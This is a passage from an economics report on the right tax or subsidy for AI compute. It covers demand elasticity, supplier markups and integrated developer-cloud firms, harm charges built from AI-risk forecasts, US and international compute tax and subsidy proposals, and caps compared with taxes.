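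Across all hosts and models on the same day, a 1% higher price is associated with 0.55% fewer tokens. That figure mixes price with quality, because better models tend to cost more. Comparing hosts of the same model raises the response to 1.08%. Also controlling for lasting differences between hosts gives 1.11%, with a margin of error from about 0.7% to 1.5%.

Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's response to be smaller in the short run, because many customers who leave one host move to another. Over several years it could be larger, as companies find new uses for cheap AI. OpenRouter's software also favours cheaper hosts when it chooses one for the customer, so it may account for part of the measured response. Closed models such as Claude are missing from the estimate because their prices hardly vary between sellers. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or Amazon.

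Another reason to doubt that 1.11% is the full response is that it implies margins of about 90% for hosts of open models, if they maximise profit. Such a seller sets its margin, as a share of price, at one divided by the percentage response of its own sales to a 1% price change. Margins of 90% are hard to believe when more than 20 companies host some of the models and open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. Customers probably react more over months than from one day to the next.

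The same rule applied to Anthropic's 85% margin gives a response of about 1.2%, which is also low for a company with strong competitors. A shortage could explain this, because a company that can't serve more customers has no reason to cut its price, even if doing so would attract many.

Business spending gives a rougher check. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* uses data from Ramp, an American payments company where he is an economist. In August and September 2026, businesses used more tokens but spent almost no more on them, which he attributes mainly to lower prices. Ramp's average price fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 on September 9, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Flat spending at falling prices is consistent with token use rising about 1% for each 1% fall in price. But models also improved over those months, and some customers switched to cheaper ones,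 so the data don't isolate the effect of price. Ramp's customers also include many technology companies. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi, also finds a response of almost exactly 1%, but it uses OpenRouter data, so it adds little independent evidence.

Consumers seem willing to switch. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* describes an October 2026 working paper by Egan, Russel, Shi and Yao based on American card payments. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of paying customers kept their subscription for a year, and the paper's model implies substantial price sensitivity. The data end in April 2026 and exclude business accounts.

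A compute tax affects these customers only by raising the developer's costs. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on compute for serving in the first half of 2026. If it passed on a 10% compute tax dollar for dollar, its prices would rise by about 1.5% and, with a demand elasticity of 1.1, use would fall by about 1.6%. If it kept its percentage margin constant instead, prices would rise by 10% and use would fall by about 10%. We can't tell from the accounts which is closer to the truth. None of these studies measures how demand for training compute responds to its price, which is also needed to apply Diamond's rule for a single tax rate.

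### Shortages and pass-through

The effect of a subsidy also depends on whether suppliers can provide more compute. In a competitive market, the share of a small subsidy that reaches buyers is

S/(S + D)

where S is the percentage by which supply rises, and D the percentage by which demand falls, when the price rises by 1%. The table assumes that D is 1.1.

| Response of supply (S) | Share of subsidy reaching buyers | Increase in compute from a 10% subsidy |
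|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 7.1% |

*Pass-through of a compute subsidy in a competitive market.*

When chips or electricity are so short that supply can't expand, a subsidy only raises the price, and suppliers keep the whole subsidy. If suppliers hold their prices down and make customers wait, the subsidy lengthens the queue instead. A tax has the opposite effects. During a shortage it prevents little harm, because other buyers still want almost all of the compute, but it can be a good source of revenue because it takes money from suppliers without much changing how much they sell.

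Supply has been tight for at least a year. In November 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". In July 2026, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly because memory chip prices had risen, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Much of the extra $20 billion would therefore buy the same equipment at a higher price, as a subsidy would in a shortage. Amazon's chief executive said that even the larger budget would leave the company short of capacity in 2026. Anthropic also says in its filing that customer demand exceeds its compute.

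These companies have a reason to tell investors that demand exceeds supply. Their sales also show that supply can grow. Nvidia's revenue rose by 20% in a single quarter and Amazon's cloud sales by 39% in a year, though higher prices may explain part of this. A temporary subsidy would probably go mostly to suppliers, but more of a permanent one would reach developers because suppliers would have time to build data centres.

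### What mergers did in other industries

No merger between an AI developer and a cloud company has yet let economists measure the effect on prices, so the best evidence comes from other industries. In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) study American cable and satellite companies that owned regional sports channels between 2000 and 2010. Owning a channel can remove a double markup but can also lead to foreclosure. They estimate how households choose what to watch and which company to subscribe to, and how channels and distributors bargain over fees, then simulate the effects of changing who owns the channels.

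On average, integration benefited consumers when federal rules ensured that rival distributors could also buy the channel. Without effective rules, the benefits were less certain, because some owners would refuse to supply their rivals. The results also suggest that each division of an integrated company valued a dollar of the other division's profit at roughly 80 cents when making decisions, so the company did not act entirely as one firm. If a weight of 0.8 replaces the ownership share in the earlier formula, a merger of separate monopolists at h = 10 lowers the right subsidy from 200 to about 88, rather than to 60.

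In 2010 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought some of their bottlers, while others stayed independent. Many bottlers also produced Dr Pepper drinks, whose owner did not take part in the mergers. Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, compare how prices changed in shops supplied by the acquired bottlers and in shops supplied by the independent ones.

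The prices of Coca-Cola's and PepsiCo's own drinks fell by about 1% where the bottler had merged, as the theory of double markups predicts. But the prices of Dr Pepper drinks from the same bottlers rose by slightly more than 1%. The merged bottlers still paid Dr Pepper's markup but now earned more on their own brands, so they gained by steering customers towards those brands.

Amazon is in a similar position to these bottlers because it sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud alongside its own. If it reduced the price of its own models after integrating further, it might raise the fees on the others. The price changes in soft drinks were much smaller than in the running example, where a merger cuts the price by a quarter. Bottlers faced competition and may already have had contracts that limited the double markup. At least some cloud companies also face competition and have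 such contracts.

### Corrective taxes on industries with market power

*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) tests Buchanan's argument on American cement plants. Cement is expensive to transport, so a few plants often dominate a region, and producing it releases a lot of carbon dioxide. The study models how plants set output, invest, enter and close over many years, then simulates several carbon policies.

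Charging plants for the full damage from their emissions lowers welfare in these simulations. Output falls too far, as Buchanan warned, and some production moves to foreign plants that don't pay the charge. Policies that return part of the revenue to plants in proportion to their output, or that also charge imports, can raise welfare. A national compute tax could have both problems, since a developer can rent machines abroad more easily than a builder can import cement.

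*Market Power in Coal Shipping and Implications for U.S. Climate Policy* (Preonas, 2024) studies American railways, which often face little competition when they deliver coal to a power plant. When natural gas became cheaper, the railways cut their markups to discourage plants from switching to it. Preonas estimates that these cuts added $2.3 billion to climate damage by keeping coal use higher. A carbon tax would probably lead railways to cut markups too, so they would bear part of the tax and emissions would fall by less than if markups stayed the same. Preonas still expects a substantial tax to raise welfare.

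The supplier in the running example likewise absorbs half of a tax, and Nvidia and the clouds have margins large enough to do this. However, the harms in the cement and coal studies are less uncertain than that of AI, because scientists can measure how much carbon dioxide a tonne of cement or coal releases.

### From a risk to a charge

The charge for an accident risk is the added probability of the accident times the loss, divided by the compute used. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and raises the probability of a $1 trillion accident by one in a million. The expected harm is $1 million, or about 14 cents per chip-hour. If the added probability is one in 10,000, the expected harm is about $14 per chip-hour, seven times the $2 supply cost in the first example.

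Published forecasts usually give the total risk from AI, not the risk from one project. They can still give a charge through the formula

h = e × p × L/C

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster, L is the loss, and C is what the world spends each year on producing compute. The last number, e, is the percentage by which p rises when the world uses 1% more compute. The result is the harm per dollar of production cost.

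Two surveys give values for p. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, put it at 0.38%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the median researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control from AI within 100 years.

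The calculation below spreads each risk evenly over the period. It sets C at $1 trillion, a round figure somewhat above the 2026 capital spending forecast for the five largest American technology firms. L is $10,000 trillion, or about $1.25 million for each person alive, and e is 1.

| Source of harm | Yearly chance | Harm per dollar of compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from electricity | Certain | $0.05 |
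| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | $0.51 |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | $4 |
| AI researchers, 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | $5 |

*Expected external harm under different assumptions.*

The first row gives the damage from a chip's carbon dioxide emissions, a measurable harm, for comparison. The damage is about 10 cents for a $2 chip-hour if the chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the electricity has roughly the US average emissions, and each tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage (an official US estimate from 2023).

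The other rows could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The forecasts are judgements about an event without precedent, and the tournament predates ChatGPT's release. The estimated harm also depends on the choice of whose lives to count and how to value them. Counting only Americans, at about $13 million a life, would give less than half the harm in the table, while including future generations could give a far larger figure.

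The least certain number may be e. If developers will build the same dangerous system anyway, more compute brings the danger forward without changing the total much, and e is well below 1. If e is 0.1, the experts' forecast gives a charge of 40 cents per dollar instead of $4. If most of the extra compute makes models safer, both e and the charge are negative. But if only compute for training and research creates the risk, the charge on that compute should be higher than in the table. Anthropic used at least 66% of its compute for training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. If the rest of the industry is similar, the charge on such compute would be up to about 50% higher.

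### The sign of the right rate

The earlier test for a single seller also works for a chain of sellers if we replace the single seller's markup with the chain's total markup. The right policy is a subsidy if that markup exceeds the harm and a tax if it is smaller.

The low markup below uses the 44% margin from PitchBook, and the middle one uses the 66% that Anthropic kept after partner fees and marketing. Both treat the cloud's price as the true cost of compute. The high markup combines Anthropic's 85% margin with Amazon's 39% margin. One of the three values of harm is for carbon dioxide, and the other two are based on estimates by the superforecasters and the AI experts.

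| Harm per dollar of compute cost | Low markup ($0.80) | Middle markup ($1.90) | High markup ($10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ($0.05) | Subsidy | Subsidy | Subsidy |
| Middle ($0.51) | Subsidy | Subsidy | Subsidy |
| High ($4) | Tax | Tax | Subsidy |

*Sign of the right rate on compute used to serve customers. Markups are per dollar of compute cost.*

If a merger eliminated the cloud's markup and the developer kept its 85% margin, the total markup in the last column would fall from about $10 to $5.70. The right policy would change from a subsidy to a tax only if the harm were between those two values.

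Accounting for the cost of public funds changes more entries in the table. If raising a dollar costs society $1.30 and demand is linear, a single seller should pay a tax once the harm exceeds 40% of its markup. This changes the right policy from a subsidy to a tax when the markup is low and the harm is at the middle level.

The subsidies also assume that the markups are lasting profits. Anthropic had an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so research and other costs are using up its high gross margin. If new developers keep entering until markups only cover such costs, as in the earlier free-entry example, the right rate in every row is a tax equal to the harm. Nvidia's operating margin of 63% is much harder to explain this way.

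## Compute taxes and subsidies in force and proposed

Governments mostly tax and subsidize things that go with compute, such as buildings, chips, electricity and sales, rather than compute itself. Some of these taxes and subsidies treat a company that uses its own compute differently from one that rents it. Their aims also differ. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that the American debate has moved on to choosing a tax before lawmakers have settled what it should achieve.

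| Measure | Who pays | What it falls on | Covers a firm's own compute? | Main aim | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sales-tax exemptions | State governments | Equipment purchases | Yes | Attracting data centres | In force |
| Full expensing | Federal government | Equipment purchases | Yes | Investment in general | In force |
| Virginia electricity tax | Data centres | Electricity use | Yes | Revenue and energy costs | In force |
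| Wyoming property bill | Data-centre owners | Land, buildings and equipment | Yes | Making data centres pay their way | Passed by a committee |
| Salinas bill | Data centres | Electricity use | Yes | Revenue for public funds | Not passed |
| Wyden draft | Data-centre operators | Gross receipts | For the largest firms | Help for workers and communities | Discussion draft |
| Moreno bill | Large AI data centres | State and local incentives | Yes | Ending those incentives | Not passed |
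| Warner bill | AI data-centre owners | Faster tax deductions | Yes | Ending a tax break, disclosure of energy and water use | Not passed |

*American laws, bills and draft bills that change the cost of compute. For the first two, the government pays by giving up or delaying revenue.*

None of these measures is mainly meant to prevent AI accidents or misuse. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed safety rules, but in a separate bill that would give the National Security Agency access to the most advanced models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

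### Tax breaks on equipment

More than 30 American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). Sales tax in northern Virginia is 6%, so the exemption saves a buyer $6 on every $100 of chips. A cloud company that rents out its chips saves as much as a developer that uses them itself.

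Full expensing, also called 100% bonus depreciation, is a federal tax break for all kinds of equipment. It lets firms deduct the full cost of a computer from their taxable profit at once, instead of over six tax years. On $100 of chips, both methods eventually save $21 at the federal tax rate of 21%. The slower deductions are worth only about $18.40 today to a firm that requires a return of 8% a year, so full expensing acts like a discount of about 2.6%.

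People disagree about whether that discount is a subsidy. The Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee call it an unnecessary incentive in their *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that full expensing is neutral because it only removes a penalty that the income tax would otherwise put on investment.

For example, a firm that requires an 8% return might consider spending $100 to receive $108 a year later. With full expensing, the deduction lowers the cost to $79 and the tax lowers the receipt to $85.32, so the return is still 8%. If the firm had to wait a year for the deduction, it would keep $106.32 on an outlay of $100, a return of 6.3%. It would then drop a project that was worth doing before tax.

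By this standard, ending full expensing for data centres alone would be a new tax on them. Roundtable Weekly, a property industry newsletter, reports that the industry also sees such changes as discriminatory penalties. But the Cato Institute's argument is weaker for data centres financed with debt. A firm that deducts both the full cost of its chips and the interest on the loan used to buy them pays less than it would under a neutral tax, and the difference is a subsidy. In setting the right rate on compute, whether the change is called a new tax or the end of a subsidy matters less than the 2.6% change in price.

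A firm also needs taxable profits to use its deductions immediately. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks of all kinds in 2025. An unprofitable developer that builds its own data centre has to save its deductions for later years. An integrated supplier can use them immediately, which gives it a cost advantage unrelated to how well it runs its machines. Developers that rent may receive some of this benefit through lower prices if cloud providers compete for their business.

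### Electricity and property taxes

Virginia's legislature ended a long budget dispute in June 2026 by keeping the sales-tax exemption and taxing the electricity that data centres use. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the tax as the first of its kind in the US. The agreement also capped the tax (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). A company that has reached a cap pays no more tax on extra electricity, so the tax stops discouraging use by the firms that use the most. In October, revenue was arriving slowly (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*).

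Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a federal version, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026). It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. If a chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the tax would be 1.4 cents per chip-hour, or 0.7% of the $2 supply cost in the first example. The tax would be about a seventh of the earlier estimate of the damage from the chip's carbon emissions, and far too small to affect a race between developers.

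Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wants a tax that rises with a data centre's energy use. Her main aims are to offset higher household electricity bills and spread the gains from AI, according to Jacobs in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*.

An electricity tax treats rented and self-supplied compute alike because it depends only on how much electricity is used. Data centres that generate their own power could escape it unless the law covers them too. Electricity use is also a poor measure of risk. Newer chips do more calculations per kilowatt-hour, so the developer with the newest chips would pay the least tax for a training run of a given size.

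On November 30, 2026, a Wyoming legislative committee voted 13-1 for a bill to tax data centres of at least an acre as industrial property, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislators Advance Bill To Tax Big Data Centers Like Factories* (2026). From the 2028 tax year, the taxable share of their market value would rise from 9.5% to 11.5%, increasing their property tax by about a fifth. One committee member worried that companies would avoid the increase by building several halls of just under an acre each. The sponsor of the one-acre threshold thought the difference in tax was too small for them to bother.

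A property tax applies no matter who uses the machines. An early draft by the Wyoming Legislature (2026) made this explicit by defining a data centre, in substance, as one that serves itself or its clients, and counting another unit of the same company as a client. The tax is the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so it may discourage a company from building a data centre but doesn't affect how much the company uses one it has already built.

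### The proposals in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal comes from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027. His draft would charge data-centre operators a percentage of their gross receipts (sales before costs). His staff suggested a low single-digit rate in an August white paper. The draft text of October 23 does not specify the rate but requires a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Wyden would also end full expensing, the research tax credit and two other tax breaks for data centres.

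The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) ties the excise to aid for workers, and Wyden published it alongside a bill to expand unemployment insurance. The white paper also cites higher energy prices and strain on local resources as reasons for the tax. It argues that the tax will not end data-centre construction, so Wyden does not intend the tax to reduce compute by much.

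Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a 10% tax on data-centre revenue in a white paper. For a cloud business with a 39% operating margin, like Amazon's, the tax would take about a quarter of operating profit if the company could not raise its prices. Like any tax on revenue, it would not cover compute that a firm uses itself unless it included a rule for valuing internal use.

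Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed the RECLAIM Act to curb competition between states for data centres. A large AI data centre would pay the federal government a tax equal to any incentives it received from state and local governments. If Virginia gave up $10 million in sales tax to attract a data centre, the company would owe the federal government $10 million. States would then have no reason to offer incentives, so the tax might raise little money. Mayer Brown reports that the bill would also deny full expensing, but Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes this provision in one place as a denial and in another as a "sense of Congress", which would have no legal force.

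Warner introduced his *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* in July. It would deny full expensing to AI data centres unless they meet a strict environmental building standard. Akin cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a think tank, that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. The sum is low partly because companies would still get their deductions later. The Tax Foundation opposes the idea and expects it to complicate the tax code and drive some AI investment abroad.

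None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January will lapse. Mayer Brown expects their sponsors to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Akin thinks lawmakers are more likely to agree on removing tax breaks than on a new excise, because some Republicans already support removing them. President Trump could veto either measure. He has told communities to make data centres pay them, and in November he threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, without giving details, according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*.

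Trump's threat concerns a problem that Wyden's white paper does not resolve. An American developer could avoid a tax on American data centres by renting machines in another country, just as foreign cement plants escaped the carbon charge in the earlier study. The white paper says that the treatment of foreign data centres serving American customers needs more thought, and suggests that America's lead in advanced data centres may limit the problem. That is more plausible at a rate of 2% than at Gallego's 10%.

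### Own use under a receipts tax

A simple receipts tax would not cover the compute that Google uses to train Gemini, because Google supplies it to itself. The tax would therefore give every developer a reason to merge with its supplier. To address this, Wyden's staff proposed a "deemed minimum" for receipts.

1. The tax authority adds up a data centre's yearly costs, including part of the cost of its buildings and equipment.
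2. It adds a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry.
3. The operator pays tax on this sum or on the data centre's actual receipts, whichever is larger.

The rule would cover every data centre of a company with large data-centre assets, for which the white paper gives the example of $25 billion. It would also cover any data centre that sells more than half of its services to one very large customer, such as one that spends $2 billion a year on them. Anthropic spent more than four times that amount on compute and infrastructure in six months. The rule would therefore prevent a cloud company from cutting the tax by selling compute to a partner at an artificially low price.

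Companies below both thresholds could still avoid the tax by supplying their own compute. A medium-sized developer with its own data centre would have no receipts from the data centre, and the deemed minimum would not apply to it, while a competitor that rented the same chips would probably bear some tax through its supplier's prices.

The comparison with actual receipts also lets the largest companies use some of their own compute tax-free. Suppose an hour of compute sells for $2 and costs $1.22, which matches Amazon's cloud margin, and the law sets the deemed minimum at cost plus 15%, or about $1.40 an hour. At a rate of 3%, the company pays 6 cents on an hour that it sells and 4.2 cents on an hour in a data centre that it keeps entirely for itself. But if it rents out three quarters of a data centre and uses the rest, its actual receipts average $1.50 per hour of capacity. These exceed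 the minimum, so it pays tax only on its sales. In this example, a company could use up to 30% of each data centre tax-free. A law that calculated the minimum separately for internal use would tax that share as well.

In the running example, a tax on receipts at Gallego's rate of 10% would have the following effects on a separate monopoly supplier and monopoly developer, and on the same two firms after a merger. The merged firm's deemed minimum is the production cost of 20 plus a 20% markup.

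| Tax | Tax per unit, separate firms | Tax per unit, merged firm | Profit gained by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 10% of receipts, own use untaxed | 6.1 | 0 | 541 |
| 10% of receipts, with a deemed minimum | 6.1 | 2.4 | 447 |

*Effect of a receipts tax on the reward for merging in the running example.*

The deemed minimum removes about two thirds of the extra reward for merging. The separate firms still pay more per unit because the supplier's markup is part of its receipts. But most of their tax comes out of that markup, so their output falls by only about 3%, from 20 to 19.4. The merged firm's output falls by the same percentage. A tax per unit of compute that raised the same revenue from the separate firms would cut their output to 18.4. A receipts tax is thus a fairly good way to raise revenue from suppliers with market power, but a poor way to discourage compute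 use.

Separate firms could also pay tax twice on the same capacity. The Tax Foundation warns that taxes on receipts accumulate when goods pass through several sellers. Suppose a data-centre company rents an hour of capacity to a cloud provider for $1.50, and the provider resells it for $2. A 3% tax on both sales comes to 10.5 cents, compared with 6 cents for a provider that owns the machines. Under the proposal in Wyden's white paper, only the operator of the data centre would normally pay, which should prevent this in simple cases. The operator would be harder to identify when one company maintains the building and another runs the computers and sells their services. A credit for tax paid at an earlier stage would prevent the double taxation.

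The theory partly supports the higher rate for hyperscalers, since a firm that charges itself no markup should face a higher tax. But the rate would apply by size, so it would also cover the compute that Amazon rents to independent developers. These developers already pay Amazon's markup, and the higher tax would be added to it. Under the theory, the higher rate would apply to the compute that Amazon uses for its own models, and a lower rate would apply to the compute it sells.

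A receipts tax is also hard on suppliers with small margins, as the Cato Institute (2026) objects. A 3% tax would take about 8% of operating profit from a cloud provider with a 39% margin and 60% from one with a 5% margin. If several low-margin providers closed, the remaining providers could charge more. The objection assumes that suppliers can't pass the tax on, but those that barely cover their costs would have to raise prices or leave the market. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's tax and wants Congress to add a charge on energy use. Such a charge would depend much less on a supplier's profit margin.

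### Taxes on chips and tokens

A tariff on imported chips would reach nearly all AI compute in the United States, because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips, including Google's TPUs. The 25% tariff that the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 was much narrower, applying to certain advanced chips but exempting imports for American data centres. It mainly allowed the government to take a share of the price of chips that pass through the country on their way to China. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from some chip sales to China. Such fees raise revenue and serve trade policy, and the exporter or its foreign customers pay them.

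A broad tariff would favour companies that design their own chips. At Nvidia's gross margin, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100, so a 25% tariff would be $25. A company that imported a similar chip of its own at production cost would pay a tariff of about $6. Google would pay somewhat more, because the partners that help it make TPUs also charge a markup, but its advantage would still be large. A fixed charge per unit of computing power would not create this advantage.

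A token tax would fall at the far end of the supply chain, on the text that models read and write. Ramzanali includes it among taxes on AI companies and their business customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested one to the news site Axios in May 2025, at perhaps 3% of a developer's revenue. He was concerned that AI could displace many workers while its profits went to a few companies.

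A tax on a developer's sales doesn't depend on who owns the data centre, so it gives the developer no reason to merge with its supplier. But it wouldn't cover compute used for training and research, which made up most of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. It would fall on serving customers, the use that markups most often justify subsidising.

A flat tax per token would add proportionally more to the price of small models, even though they use far less compute per token than large ones. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 15% to the average price that Ramp's customers paid in September 2026, and 50% to the price of a small model that costs 20 cents per million. Amodei's proposed tax would not have this problem because it is a percentage of revenue.

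### The case against taxing an input

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists at the University of Virginia, argue against taxing compute to raise general revenue, at least in the early stages of AI's development. They start from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 theorem that a government with a good enough set of other taxes should not tax the inputs firms use in production, because it can raise the same money by taxing what people consume.

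Suppose a firm can do a job with $10 of compute or $10.50 of office work. A 10% tax on compute raises the cost of using compute to $11, so the firm chooses office work. The job now uses 50 cents more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would raise money without changing the firm's choice of method.

Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to weaken the tax system. Ramzanali cites their figure that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. If AI displaces workers, Korinek and Lockwood would first rely more on consumption taxes. They would tax AI systems directly only later, when autonomous systems produce most output and use so much of it themselves that taxing human consumption is no longer enough. The rate would balance revenue today against slower growth.

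The theorem assumes that production harms nobody outside the market, so it does not rule out a Pigouvian tax on compute to correct such harm. It applies to the part of the rate that raises revenue. In the earlier table, where raising a public dollar costs $1.30, the right tax for four developers exceeded the harm because the government could tax only compute. If it could tax finished AI services instead, it would raise some of that revenue at a lower cost, especially where firms can replace compute with other inputs.

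The theorem also assumes competitive markets, or a government that can tax away pure profits. Where suppliers charge markups, firms already use too little compute and too much of other inputs. This is another argument against a revenue tax on compute and may even justify a subsidy. But the markups also mean that a tax on suppliers' profits could raise money without affecting how much compute they sell.

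Other economists object that governments can't always compensate people who lose their jobs. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a tax on robots can be optimal while workers too old to change occupations are still working, but that the optimal tax is zero once they have retired. If this applies to AI, a compute tax to help displaced workers should be temporary and limited to compute that replaces people, which an ordinary compute tax can't single out.

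*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) finds that American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on equipment and software. Warren likewise calls the present rules "a tax penalty for hiring human beings". A compute tax could partly offset this bias, but lower taxes on labour would address it directly, without making firms that don't intend to replace workers pay more for computing.

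### Public compute and vouchers

Governments also provide compute themselves or pay part of a user's rental bill. The stated aims of these programs do sometimes include safety, along with science and industrial policy.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. It gives researchers free access to government supercomputers and to capacity that companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon contribute. The first call for projects concentrated on safe and trustworthy AI. In 2025, California set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cluster whose purposes in law include developing safe AI. Such programmes mainly serve universities and small organisations, so they have little direct effect on the price leading developers pay for compute.

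The British government's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Ministers plan to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, and the AI Security Institute has priority access for its research. The government avoids a cloud company's markup by owning the machine, but it still pays Nvidia's markup on the chips.

The European Union directs its support more towards industry. Its "AI factories" give start-ups and small firms free time on public supercomputers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for larger sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Companies and governments would build them together. The Commission wants to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers as well as help its developers. If private partners may use a site's capacity for their own models, public money could create new integrated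 suppliers, so the terms of access for outsiders will matter.

India rents capacity from private suppliers instead of building its own. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees. The program selects suppliers by tender and pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. In 2025, users paid an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour for a chip. Because the tender fixes prices in advance, a supplier can't raise its price in response to the subsidy, as the supplier did in the earlier voucher example. But the government needs enough bidders to get a low price.

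In China, cities issue vouchers that firms can spend on rented compute. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. Some provinces offer an electricity subsidy that also covers compute that companies supply to themselves. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The subsidy is meant to offset those chips' higher power consumption and support domestic chip makers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which run their own data centres and develop their own models, are among the companies that stand to gain.

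## Compute caps, thresholds and separation rules under integrated suppliers

Governments that want to prevent AI accidents have mostly considered rules rather than taxes. They can cap developers' compute, impose requirements on large training runs, or stop cloud companies from developing models. A supplier's markup and its ties to developers affect how well each rule works.

### A cap compared with a tax

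In the running example, a merged supplier and developer sells 40 units. If each unit does harm of 60, the best output is 20. A tax of 40 per unit brings output down to 20, and so does a cap of 20 units on the firm's compute. Customers pay 80 per unit either way. But the tax raises 800 for the government and leaves the firm a profit of 400, while the cap raises nothing and leaves the firm 1,200. If raising a public dollar costs society $1.30, replacing the 800 with other taxes costs society an extra 240.

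The government could auction permission to use compute, but a merged firm without rivals would be the only bidder and could offer almost nothing. A minimum bid of 40 would solve this and have the same effect as the tax.

When the supplier and the developer are separate, a cap gives the supplier the money that a tax would have raised. At a harm of 70, the best output is 10 and the right tax is again 40, which would raise 400. Under a cap of 10, the supplier raises its price from 60 to 80 and keeps that 400. The developer earns 100 under either policy. A cloud company that expects some limit on compute therefore has good reason to lobby for a cap rather than a tax.

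A cap and a tax reliably produce the same output only if the government knows the demand for compute. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares them when the government doesn't know demand. A tax fixes the extra cost of each unit and lets the quantity vary, while a binding cap fixes the quantity. Suppose the government sets its policy for the merged firm, and customers then turn out to value each unit at 10 more or 10 less than expected.

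| Harm per unit | Best output | Output with a tax of 40 | Output with a cap of 20 | Average loss with the tax | Average loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 30 or 10 | 25 or 15 | 20 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 60 at the 20th unit, rising by 5 per unit | 21.7 or 18.3 | 25 or 15 | 20 | 33 | 8 |

*A tax and a cap on a merged firm when demand is uncertain. Losses are in welfare, compared with the best output.*

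The tax does better than the cap unless the harm per unit rises steeply with output. A merger strengthens the case for a cap. With a merged firm, the tax is better as long as the harm per unit rises by less than 3 with each extra unit. With separate firms, that limit is 7, because their two markups make output under a tax respond less to changes in demand.

Weitzman also showed that uncertainty about the harm alone doesn't favour either policy. The result changes if harm and demand rise together, as they might when a breakthrough makes compute more valuable and more dangerous. In the first row of the table, if the harm rose or fell by 10 along with demand, the best output would always be 20 and the cap would be exactly right.

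Harm from ordinary chatbot mistakes probably grows in proportion to use, which favours a tax. The risk of a system escaping human control above some level of capability would favour a cap, but nobody knows what that level is. A fixed cap would also become looser over time, because better training methods keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount of compute.

### Permits and hoarding

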